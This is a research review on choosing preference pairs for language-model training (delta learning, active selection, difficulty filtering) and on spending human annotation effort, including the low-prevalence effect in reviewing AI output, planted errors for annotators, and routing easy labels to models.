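A pair can be good training data even if it provides little information about the gap between two scores. In several large experiments, training on pairs with a clear winner produced better models than training on close pairs. This is a weak reason to pay people to label clear pairs, because developers can often identify the winner for free.

### Meta's filters

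In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 researchers cared most about accuracy on distinct responses. They found that their margin for strong preferences improved the helpfulness reward model most on pairs that were easy to separate.

A year later, Meta removed close pairs from the data for Llama 3's reward model. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train their models, quotes Meta as using all its preference data "after filtering out samples with similar responses". This probably did little harm, since Llama 2's reward models had done only slightly better than chance on the closest pairs.

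Meta also pruned low-difficulty examples at some stage, but the survey finds it unclear whether this applied to preference pairs or only to the example answers that a model learns to imitate. Removing hard examples made Meta's benchmark results worse. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a filter that kept a code example only if an earlier Llama model gave it full marks for correctness and style. Results fell mainly because the filter removed too many challenging prompts, and Meta had to revise some of the hardest answers until they passed. This filter was applied to example answers, but one that keeps only clear preference pairs could remove hard prompts in the same way.

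### The delta learning hypothesis

Most of the later evidence comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely it has become since training began:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability the model now assigns to response y, π_ref(y) is the probability the original model assigned to it, and β is a constant. Researchers call r the implicit reward, and it replaces the score in the usual reward-model loss.

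Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a difference in quality between two responses (the delta) can be enough to improve a model, even one that already writes better than either response. In their simplest experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B, which initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1. Reversing the preference cut it to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

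The winner of every pair was known in advance, yet the pairs had a very large effect on the model's behaviour. The effect went too far, and the model began turning nearly every word into a heading. The pairs showed that more headings were better, but not how many were enough.

The effect also appeared in ordinary training. The researchers removed every response written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

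Geng and colleagues ran their largest test on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. The standard recipe for that training, Tülu 3, has GPT-4o score strong models' responses to 271,000 prompts, at a cost of about $10,000. The researchers instead took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B, so nobody had to judge the responses. The model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 when trained on the Tülu 3 data.

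The larger model did not always write the better response. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on only 80.5% of the pairs. But the model trained on GPT-4o's labels instead of the rule's averaged 62.9, which is no improvement. Apparently, a labelling method that is right on average can still work with many wrong labels if the errors are not all in the same direction.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple case, in which a student and two teachers are all linear classifiers. Let α be the cosine similarity between a classifier's weights and the correct ones, so that 1 is perfect. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The useful part of that movement is proportional to

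(α_chosen − α_rejected)(1 − α_student²)

With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 and a student at 0.8, the useful part is 0.072. The student improves even though it is better than both teachers, as long as their errors do not reinforce its own by more than this. With many dimensions, the errors are usually almost unrelated. For a student at 0.95, the useful part falls to about 0.02, so the same pairs help less as the student improves.

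The researchers built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap between chosen and rejected responses reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Training made the model worse when responses from the 72-billion-parameter model were chosen over those from the 32-billion or the 14-billion one. In both cases, the rejected responses were probably much better than anything the trained model could write, and DPO lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected responses.

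### Gaps between models and gaps within pairs

The gap between two models is an average, and the gap within an individual pair can be much larger or smaller. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the two gaps separately by training Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on solutions to mathematics problems.

They first varied the gap between models by having a small model, s1-3B, write every rejected solution and progressively stronger models write the chosen ones. As the gap widened, results barely changed in mathematics but improved steadily in science and programming. An LLM judge also rated how well each step followed from the one before. The average difference in rating between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 points when s1-7B wrote the chosen ones to 2.08 when Nemotron-49B did.

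They then fixed the two models and selected the pairs with the largest gaps. Training on 5,000 of these gave an accuracy on hard mathematics problems within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500. They did not compare this with training on 5,000 random pairs, so part of the saving may only mean that the model needed fewer than 16,500 pairs, however they were chosen.

Whether the final answers were correct made surprisingly little difference. The model's accuracy rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when it learned to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones. All four possible combinations brought a gain, even preferring incorrect solutions over correct ones, and the worst reached 71.9%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned mainly from the quality of the reasoning. DPO on solutions of this kind may instead help a little whatever the labels, although reversing the labels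 made models worse in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

### ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine rules for choosing pairs of responses. Thirty open models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered about 60,000 prompts. A group of small reward models predicted each response's score, and the spread of their predictions measured their uncertainty. Most rules picked two responses per prompt for an LLM judge to label, and the reward models learned from each batch of 64 prompts before moving to the next.

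The researchers then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each finished dataset in two ways. They trained one version with DPO and tested it on four benchmarks, on which the model averaged 50.6% before this training. They trained the other as a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, where the starting score was 29.0%. The table gives the gains in percentage points. The judge's quality ratings run from 1 to 5.

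| Rule | Which two responses it picks | Quality, chosen / rejected | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B, every time | 4.55 / 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | A probable best and a probable worst | 4.75 / 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 4.71 / 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst, after judging all 30 | 4.93 / 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
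| Random | Any two | 4.52 / 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | 4.75 / 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| DTS | Two probable bests | 4.86 / 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain prediction | 3.67 / 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| MaxMinLCB | A reliably strong response and its toughest rival | 4.86 / 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |

The four rules with the widest gaps did far better than the rest after DPO. DTS and MaxMinLCB, which come from research on finding the best option with few comparisons, found excellent responses but paired them with others almost as good. Models trained on the resulting data did worse than models trained on random pairs.

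The gap mattered less for reward models. InfoMax, with an average gap of only half a point, came within 1.5 points of DRTS, less than the two points the researchers treat as a meaningful difference. DeltaQwen, the best rule for DPO, was by far the worst for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. If the same model writes every chosen response, a reward model could fit the data by learning to recognise that model's style. DeltaQwen's wide gaps cannot be the reason, because MaxMin had wider gaps and still produced a good reward model.

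Their claim to match earlier methods with one-sixth of the data applies to DPO, which did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 chosen at random or by the UltraFeedback rule. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs, about a third fewer, to match a full dataset collected without active selection.

Repeated runs further weaken the case that DRTS and DeltaUCB improve reward models more than random pairs do. Across five random seeds, their average gains after DPO were 11.4 and 10.1 points, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. Their average gains for reward models were 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the 27.8 points from random pairs in the main comparison.

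Much of the improvement after DPO comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares chat responses. Without it, the average gain is 8.3 points for DRTS, 7.7 for DeltaQwen and 3.6 for random pairs, so both still beat random pairs, but by less. DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed among the best rules with two other training methods, IPO and SimPO, while DeltaQwen did much worse.

These results fit poorly with a plateau at a gap of 0.55. Random pairs had an average gap of 0.96, yet pairs with gaps above 2.5 trained much better models. The two studies used different judges and scoring methods, so a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other. Variety may also matter, since each of Geng and colleagues' datasets drew on only two models.

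### When random pairs do as well

In *Random is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from actively selecting which pairs to label. They used online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the responses and new labels arrive as it changes. Their active rule first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters, this rule won no more comparisons than random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took 20.2 times as long.

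The active rule did make training more stable for one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When the model was being trained to avoid harmful answers, random pairs lowered its general benchmark accuracy by an average of 12.35 points with one judge, and results varied widely between runs, while the active rule lowered it by only 0.39 points. Oh and colleagues consider this benefit too narrow to justify the extra time.

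The rule that failed to beat random selection favours large gaps, as DRTS and DeltaUCB do, so the result is not evidence for close pairs. The studies may have reached different results because they had different responses to choose from. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a very large model's answer with a tiny model's, while Oh and colleagues had to choose among answers from one model, which were probably more alike. Their rule also measured the gap using the implicit rewards of the model being trained. If those already differ widely, the model has largely learned to tell the two responses apart. Neither study tested these explanations, and Oh and colleagues tried only one active rule.

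Both studies used models in place of human annotators. On AlpacaEval, Melikidze and colleagues' judge matched human choices 62.7% of the time. Oh and colleagues tried judges ranging from an older DeBERTa-based reward model to GPT-5. With the DeBERTa judge, some trained models won more than 90% of their comparisons even though their general accuracy fell by more than ten points.

Close pairs might be less useful with human labels than they appear here. A model that scores responses to several decimal places can break near-ties consistently, whereas people often contradict themselves when judging them.

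### Pairs that are difficult for the model

A comparison that is obvious to a judge may be difficult for the model in training. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, use that difference to select training pairs. They score each pair by taking the gap between the two responses' rewards from a separate reward model and subtracting the gap between their implicit rewards from the model in training, ignoring the sign of each gap. If the first gap is 5 and the second is 0.5, the pair scores 4.5. If both are 5, it scores zero, because the model has nothing left to learn from it. A near-tie also scores close to zero. In their tests on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, training on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores produced better models than training on the same number chosen by either gap alone.

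Ignoring the signs protects against errors by the reward model. In one example, the reward model favoured the wrong answer by 6.2 points and the trained model favoured the right one by 5.5. The pair would look extremely valuable if signs were counted, with a score of 11.7, but it scores only 0.7 without them, below the dataset's average of about 1.3.

*Less is More* (2025) also combines several measures, but gives low priority to any pair with a small or negative gap on even one of them. Its implicit rewards come from small models trained on a sample of the data, so they provide a second estimate of each pair's gap, not a measure of what the final model has yet to learn. The paper finds that implicit rewards correlate only weakly with those from an outside reward model, so the second estimate can add information.

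Two other studies reach opposite conclusions about the hardest pairs. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of a dataset and measured their loss on the other half. A pair has a high loss when the model prefers the response that the label rejects. Including the high-loss pairs in DPO training reduced the win rate by 9.4% across four models.

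Mislabelling does not seem to be the main cause, since reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not help. Gao and colleagues argue that these pairs exceed what the model can learn, citing their finding that the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. But reversing the labels would not help with near-ties or contested comparisons either, because the reversed label would be about as likely to be wrong as the original.

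Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping the hardest pairs. Using a model that already had preference training, they ranked pairs by the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and kept the lowest tenth. They describe these as pairs with small gaps, but the gap is negative when the model favours the rejected response, and negative gaps rank lowest. If the model disagreed with more than 10% of the labels, which is likely, it disagreed with the label on every pair they kept.

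On all four datasets, models trained on this tenth did better than models trained on a random tenth. Win rates after DPO were 0.8 to 2.0 points higher, and reward models scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher on RewardBench. The improvement held for SHP, one of the few datasets in this line of research with human labels. But in three of the four cases, the reward models did worse than those trained on all the data. Training on this tenth of the Skywork data gave 61.4% accuracy on reasoning items, compared with 83.5% for the full set.

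Qi and colleagues also tested the method from Gao and colleagues on UltraFeedback, where it did worse than random selection, with a win rate of 15.7% against 17.5%. But they kept only a tenth of the data, while Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half. Very easy pairs may make a poor training set on their own but still be useful as part of a larger one.

Some of the conflict may arise because pairs can be difficult for a model for different reasons. A model can prefer the wrong response because it has missed an error it could learn to notice, or because the label is arbitrary. More training should help with the first kind of pair but not the second, and a high loss does not distinguish them. Huang and colleagues try to distinguish them by requiring a judge to see a clear winner.

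### Scheduling comparisons to rank a fixed set

Close pairs have a clearer advantage when the goal is to rank a fixed list. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with hidden scores and tested ways of choosing which pairs to compare. Their best method works like a Swiss chess tournament. It pairs items at random in the first round, then favours the pairs that current estimates suggest are most evenly matched and drops those whose winner is already clear.

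This method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to produce a more accurate ranking. But 100 items form only 4,950 different pairs, so the random schedule compared each pair about three and a half times on average.

The simulation involved no people and trained no language model. It estimated only 100 scores and did not have to generalise to new items. A reward model does have to score new responses, which favours somewhat more predictable pairs. The tournament method must also wait for each round's results before choosing the next pairs, whereas a developer can send random pairs to annotators all at once.

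### From easy pairs to hard tasks

If training a model on easy examples also improves it on hard ones, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation, developers need fewer hard labels. A direct test would be to train one model on easy pairs and another on the same number of hard pairs, then compare them on the same hard tasks. The experiments on delta learning offer only indirect evidence.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B both scored lower than Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the GSM8K mathematics problems, but training on pairs of their responses raised Tülu's score from 76.0% to 81.5%. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs of mathematics solutions improved results in science and programming, and gains were larger when the gap between the paired models was wider. The science and programming tasks were not in the training data, but that does not make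 them harder than the mathematics.

Easy pairs look less useful for training reward models. DeltaQwen's pairs produced the best chat model in the comparison but the worst reward model on RewardBench 2, where the differences between responses can be subtle. Pairs that train a good chat model therefore may not train a good reward model. The result doesn't prove that easy pairs fail to teach fine distinctions, because DeltaQwen's limited variety probably explains much of it.

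### Useful data and useful human labels

Much of the disagreement about obvious pairs comes from confusing the value of a pair with the value of its human label. A pair may be excellent training data, but if its winner is known in advance, asking a person to label it adds almost nothing.

Suppose a pair improves training by v if its label is right and harms it by v if the label is wrong. A person is right with probability h, and a free guess, such as assuming the larger model wins, is right with probability q. The person's label is worth 2v(h − q) more than the guess. If both are right 99% of the time, the person's label adds nothing, however large v is. If an expert is right 95% of the time and the guess 60%, the expert's label adds 0.7v, so the expert's time can be worth paying for even on a pair with a smaller v.

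Geng and colleagues' relabelling experiment measured something close to this extra value, with GPT-4o as the annotator. Its labels lowered the average score by 0.5 points. Having people label one pair for each of the 271,000 prompts would have cost about $27,000 to $190,000, based on Skywork's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. People might have corrected errors that GPT-4o missed, but the size rule had already matched the established recipe without human labels.

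The clearest case is DeltaQwen, which pairs a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one. It requires no annotation, and it gave the largest gain after DPO of any rule in the comparison. DRTS and DeltaUCB requested a label for every pair, but they selected pairs for which their reward models already predicted a large gap. The judge's average ratings for DRTS were 4.75 for the chosen response and 1.97 for the rejected one, which suggests that the winner was rarely in doubt. Predictions could probably have supplied some of the labels that these rules saved and many of those they still requested.

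Guessing that the larger or stronger model gave the better answer is least reliable when model size and strength don't predict the winner, for example when two capable models disagree about a proof or when readers want different things from an answer. If an expert is right 95% of the time, the guess is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the two would differ on about 41 of every 100 pairs, and the expert would be right on 38 of those.

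## Whether easy work takes effort from hard cases

Paying for obvious judgements wastes money, but it weakens oversight of hard cases only if those cases would otherwise have received the time. The claim that easy work crowds out hard work has four premises:

1. The oversight budget is fixed.
2. The people who judge easy cases could judge hard ones instead.
3. Hard cases have too few labels.
4. More labels would lead to better verdicts on them.

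All four are most likely to hold when specialists spend their time on easy items from their own field. Easy work could also do harm without using up the budget, because a reviewer who has read hundreds of harmless transcripts may miss the harmful one. Experiments on rare targets support this concern, although most used images instead of text.

### Budgets and pools of annotators

Spending on human judgement has been growing across the industry. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day in late 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's website listed the figure as about $2 million by January 2026. A laboratory with a growing budget can buy more hard judgements without buying fewer easy ones.

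A single project is more likely to have a fixed budget. If obvious comparisons take up 20% of its paid hours, dropping them leaves time for 25% more of everything else. That would reduce standard errors by about 11%, a modest but useful improvement.

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has publicly shifted its hiring from generalists to specialists. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 people from its annotation team, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes the company's promise to expand its specialist team tenfold. Competition between the two groups for the same money could explain this shift, but the shift doesn't prove that the layoffs paid for the hiring. The expansion may also have stalled, since Miller's *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory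 Pressure* (2026) reported in June that xAI had paused hiring specialists for Grok.

Money is easier to move from easy work to hard cases than people are. HelpSteer3 required annotators to have a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for languages other than English. Those subsets made up 54% of the pairs. Dropping obvious pairs could have freed general annotators' time, but most of them could not have helped with these subsets.

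Specialists also cost more. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs, which tracks job advertisements, gave a median of $90 an hour for mathematics and science roles open to US residents, and the same for red-teaming. The median for all AI training work was $50, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), but that figure includes jobs in lower-wage countries. Rates also vary widely by platform, with medians of $300 on one and $24 on another for law, medicine and finance.

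These rates give a rough cost per judgement. Suppose a general annotator paid $50 an hour spends 56 seconds on an easy comparison, and a specialist paid $90 an hour spends seven minutes on a hard one. Both times are close to averages from the timing studies. The easy comparison costs 78 cents and the hard one $10.50, so dropping 1,000 easy comparisons would pay for only about 74 hard ones, excluding vendor fees.

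Within a pool of specialists, easy work more plausibly takes effort from hard cases. Strong ratings were common in HelpSteer3's code subset, so software engineers probably spent some of their time on pairs with a clear winner. Those engineers were qualified to judge harder pairs, so time saved on the easy ones could have gone to the hard ones.

### Whether hard cases need more labels

Developers sometimes collect several labels for a hard case and then don't use them. NVIDIA, for example, dropped pairs from its HelpSteer datasets when annotators disagreed widely about them. Close comparisons also weren't scarce at Meta, where they became more common as its chat models improved.

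Content moderation provides better evidence of a shortage. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers labelled posts from the social network Bluesky by hand. They judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, compared with 34.6% of what they called near-moderated posts, which Bluesky's moderation system had left unlabelled. If both kinds took equally long to read, reviewers would have found about 13 times as many unsafe posts per hour by checking near-moderated posts instead of random ones.

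Whether extra labels improve a verdict depends on why the case is hard. When a comparison is hard to check, extra labels help if each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. If annotators are right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among five is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 15 is right about 79% of the time.

But when most reviewers would miss an error, a majority vote is less likely to catch it than a single reviewer, and how a developer combines the labels matters more than how many there are. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the physicians who reviewed them caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. If each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of catching an error, a majority will catch it only 16% of the time, but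 at least one will catch it 83% of the time. Sending any flagged message for a closer check would therefore find far more errors, though it would also raise more false alarms.

Extra labels can measure how opinion divides on a contested comparison, but they can't settle it. The standard error on an even split is 25 percentage points with four annotators and five with 100. With 100, a developer would know with some confidence that about half of people prefer the longer answer, but would still have to decide which half to please or whether to offer both.

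### Inconsistent annotators

Some labels may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses, and found 44 cases where one person's scores for the same response differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They judged that the content gave people no basis for a stable preference in 25 of these cases. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Labels on an easy item with nothing to judge can therefore be as erratic as labels on a contested one.

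Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They split the annotators into two halves by consistency, and the more consistent half rated the prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. To imitate the small panels that developers use, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the cut-off for harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

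The detailed results make it less clear that inconsistency caused the flips. Compared with votes drawn from everyone, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, but 11 also flipped when only the less consistent half did. Some prompts are probably so close to the cut-off that almost any change in the panel would flip them. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would have shown how many, but the paper doesn't report one.

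The measure of consistency is also open to question. For each theme, such as privacy, the researchers divided the variance of a person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who gives every privacy prompt a similar score therefore counts as consistent, while someone who rates a mild request at 20 and a dangerous one at 90 can count as inconsistent, even if the distinction is correct. The stricter half's ratings may have been more uniform without being more reliable.

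The result shows that a harm verdict can depend heavily on who votes, but it doesn't establish which verdict is right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators improves reward models. Developers would also find it hard to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance, because inconsistency persisted among those who passed attention checks, and age, education, income and politics predicted almost none of it.

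### Rare targets among many easy negatives

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In a typical experiment, people look at a series of displays and say whether each contains a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In an early study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

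People might miss rare targets because they get worse at telling targets from other things (lower sensitivity) or because they demand more evidence before saying yes (a stricter criterion). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* to separate these explanations. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards "no target" by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

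The true shift may be smaller. Small studies tended to find larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The researchers also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, so expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the shift.

Miss rates can be high in real work too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity can't explain all of these misses, because some tumours and weapons would be hard to see however often they appeared.

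Boredom may be part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If they are right, a long run of easy cases could harm performance even when reviewers have plenty of time for each one.

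### How far the findings apply to AI output

Red-team review resembles these experiments most closely, because a reviewer looks for a rare violation and usually finds none. In Anthropic's bug bounty for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.19% of attacks succeeded, so 10,000 transcripts would contain about 19 successes. Reviewers would miss about one at a 7% miss rate and about six at 30%. They could miss more, since few laboratory studies have tested targets rarer than 1%. They could also miss fewer, since some successful attacks are much easier to notice than a T among Ls.

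Preference comparisons fit the pattern less well. An annotator has to choose a response every time, so they can't fall into the habit of answering "nothing there". The nearest equivalent to a rare target is a serious error late in a fluent response. An annotator who has seen few such errors may stop reading before reaching it.

Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people learned after every display whether they had been right. In some categorisation tasks without feedback, people have instead widened a category as examples of it became rare. Red-team reviewers who see almost no violations and never learn whether their verdicts were correct might therefore start flagging responses that are merely rude. Too many easy transcripts could lead to either missed violations or false alarms.

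Studies show that people reviewing AI output miss errors, but they don't show that easy cases are the cause. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any warning. People were often highly confident while missing the silent defects, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

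These experiments compared kinds of output and ways of displaying it, but did not vary the share of easy cases. The errors people missed may simply have been hard to find. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so even their basic error rates may not match those of people who do the job every day.

### Easy items that developers include on purpose

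Some judgements are predictable because the developer already knows the answer. Developers mix these items, called gold questions, into ordinary work to check who is paying attention. They learn nothing new about the items, but they use the results to exclude annotators, give some annotators' labels more weight or award bonuses. Developers also use known answers in training. For NVIDIA's original HelpSteer dataset, annotators took a course and had to pass preliminary assignments before joining the project.

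Showing annotators some items twice is a cheap way to measure their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats help to distinguish random clicking from a settled opinion, even though they may look redundant in a dataset.

Adding known targets can also improve attention, at least in visual search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. In some blocks they mixed in 50 more displays that all had a T, and pointed it out after each response. This raised the share of displays with a target to 25%, and the students found more of the targets in the original 250.

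The planted targets mostly helped the students find similar targets. When the students had to look for both T and O, they got better at detecting each letter in proportion to how often the researchers had planted it. Eye tracking suggested that the planted letters drew the students' gaze towards similar shapes, without making them search more of the display. If this carries over to text, gold questions in which one response is gibberish will do little to help annotators notice a wrong dose in an otherwise sensible answer. Developers would need to plant errors like the ones they want people to find.

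Airports already use a version of this method. Software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners when they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues cite research which found that airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that had not.

Planting known cases among those to be reviewed isn't always the best use of reviewers' time. In a breast screening experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that doing so did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms.

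### Planted errors and pay

Annotators increasingly see an AI assistant's suggested answer before giving their own. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, someone who copies every suggestion will be too, and will pass most gold questions. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that as the assistant's error rate approaches zero, any system that pays only for accuracy has to pay ever more to make checking worthwhile.

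A simple version of their model shows why. Let e be the annotator's effort, from 0 to 1, and suppose that e is also the chance of catching an error and that effort costs e²/2. The assistant is wrong with probability p, and the annotator earns R for each correct answer. The expected payoff is

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2,

which is highest at e = pR. To get an effort of 0.8, the developer must pay 80 per correct answer if the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, and 800 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The effort itself costs the annotator only 0.32.

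Yin and colleagues' solution is to make the assistant deliberately give a wrong answer in a fraction ρ of tasks, and pay a bonus b for each planted error the annotator corrects. The annotator's best level of effort is then e = ρb, which doesn't depend on how accurate the assistant is. With errors planted in 10% of tasks and a bonus of 8, effort is again 0.8, but the average bonus is only 0.64 per task. The developer leaves the planted tasks out of the final estimate and gives the remaining tasks more weight to compensate.

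An annotator who can recognise planted errors at a glance will check only the tasks that contain them. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest reusing real mistakes that the assistant made and people corrected. The developer knows the right answer to such a task, but the annotator has to work it out, so it takes as much effort as a hard case.

The evidence for this scheme is mathematical proof and simulation. Simulated annotators reached the same precision as under other methods for about 80% less money on survey data and about 70% less on protein data. The model assumes that annotators know how often to expect planted errors and choose their effort to maximise their gain. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* gives some support for the bonus. People in that study found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones, but how often a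 target appeared had a stronger effect than the reward.

### A direct test of crowding-out

None of these studies gave the same annotators the same hours while varying the mix of easy and hard AI outputs. Researchers could do this by asking software engineers to compare pieces of code, because running tests can confirm the right answers. Each engineer would work three two-hour sessions in random order, with obvious comparisons making up 20% of one session, 50% of another and 80% of the third. The remaining comparisons would be hard to check, with an error in one response. Hourly pay would remove the incentive to rush, and the researchers would withhold feedback because it changes how people respond to rare targets.

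The experiment would measure lost time and lost attention separately. If an easy comparison takes 56 seconds and a hard one seven minutes, an engineer would get through about 17 hard comparisons in the session with the fewest easy ones and 11 in the session with the most, because the easy ones take up time. If the easy ones also reduced attention, the engineer would judge a smaller share of the hard comparisons correctly. Some hard comparisons of matched difficulty should appear at the same points in every session, so that tiredness doesn't distort this measure.

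A fourth session could have as many hard comparisons per hour as the 80% session, with breaks instead of the easy ones. If people were more accurate with breaks, the easy comparisons probably tired them. If they were less accurate, the easy comparisons may have helped them stay alert or remember what a good answer looks like.

For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60%, the trial would need about 350 hard judgements per mix. Paying 32 engineers $90 an hour for the four sessions would cost about $23,000. A real trial would need more people, because one person's judgements are not fully independent. The researchers could also train a reward model on the labels from each mix and test it on new hard comparisons, since the mix that produces the most accurate labels may not produce the best model.

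## Giving the easy cases to a model and the hard ones to people

To spend less human time on obvious judgements, a developer has to recognise them before a person sees them. The usual method is routing, in which a model judges every item and people judge only those on which the model is unsure. Routing can produce more accurate labels than either people or the model alone. But in the two studies that allow the calculation, people never saw about half of the errors they most needed to catch, because the items looked safe to leave to a model.

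### The procedure

Routing has five steps:

1. A model labels every item.
2. The developer computes a confidence score for each label.
3. The developer sets a threshold.
4. People judge the items that score below the threshold, and the model's labels stand for the rest.
5. People also judge a random sample from above the threshold, to measure how often the confident labels are wrong.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the first four steps at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from the responses of Google's Gemini models and built a model that searched the web and rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence, using the most common verdict as the label and the share of runs that agreed as the confidence score. For the 280 sentences that scored 0.62 or less, they replaced the model's label with the majority vote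 of several online workers.

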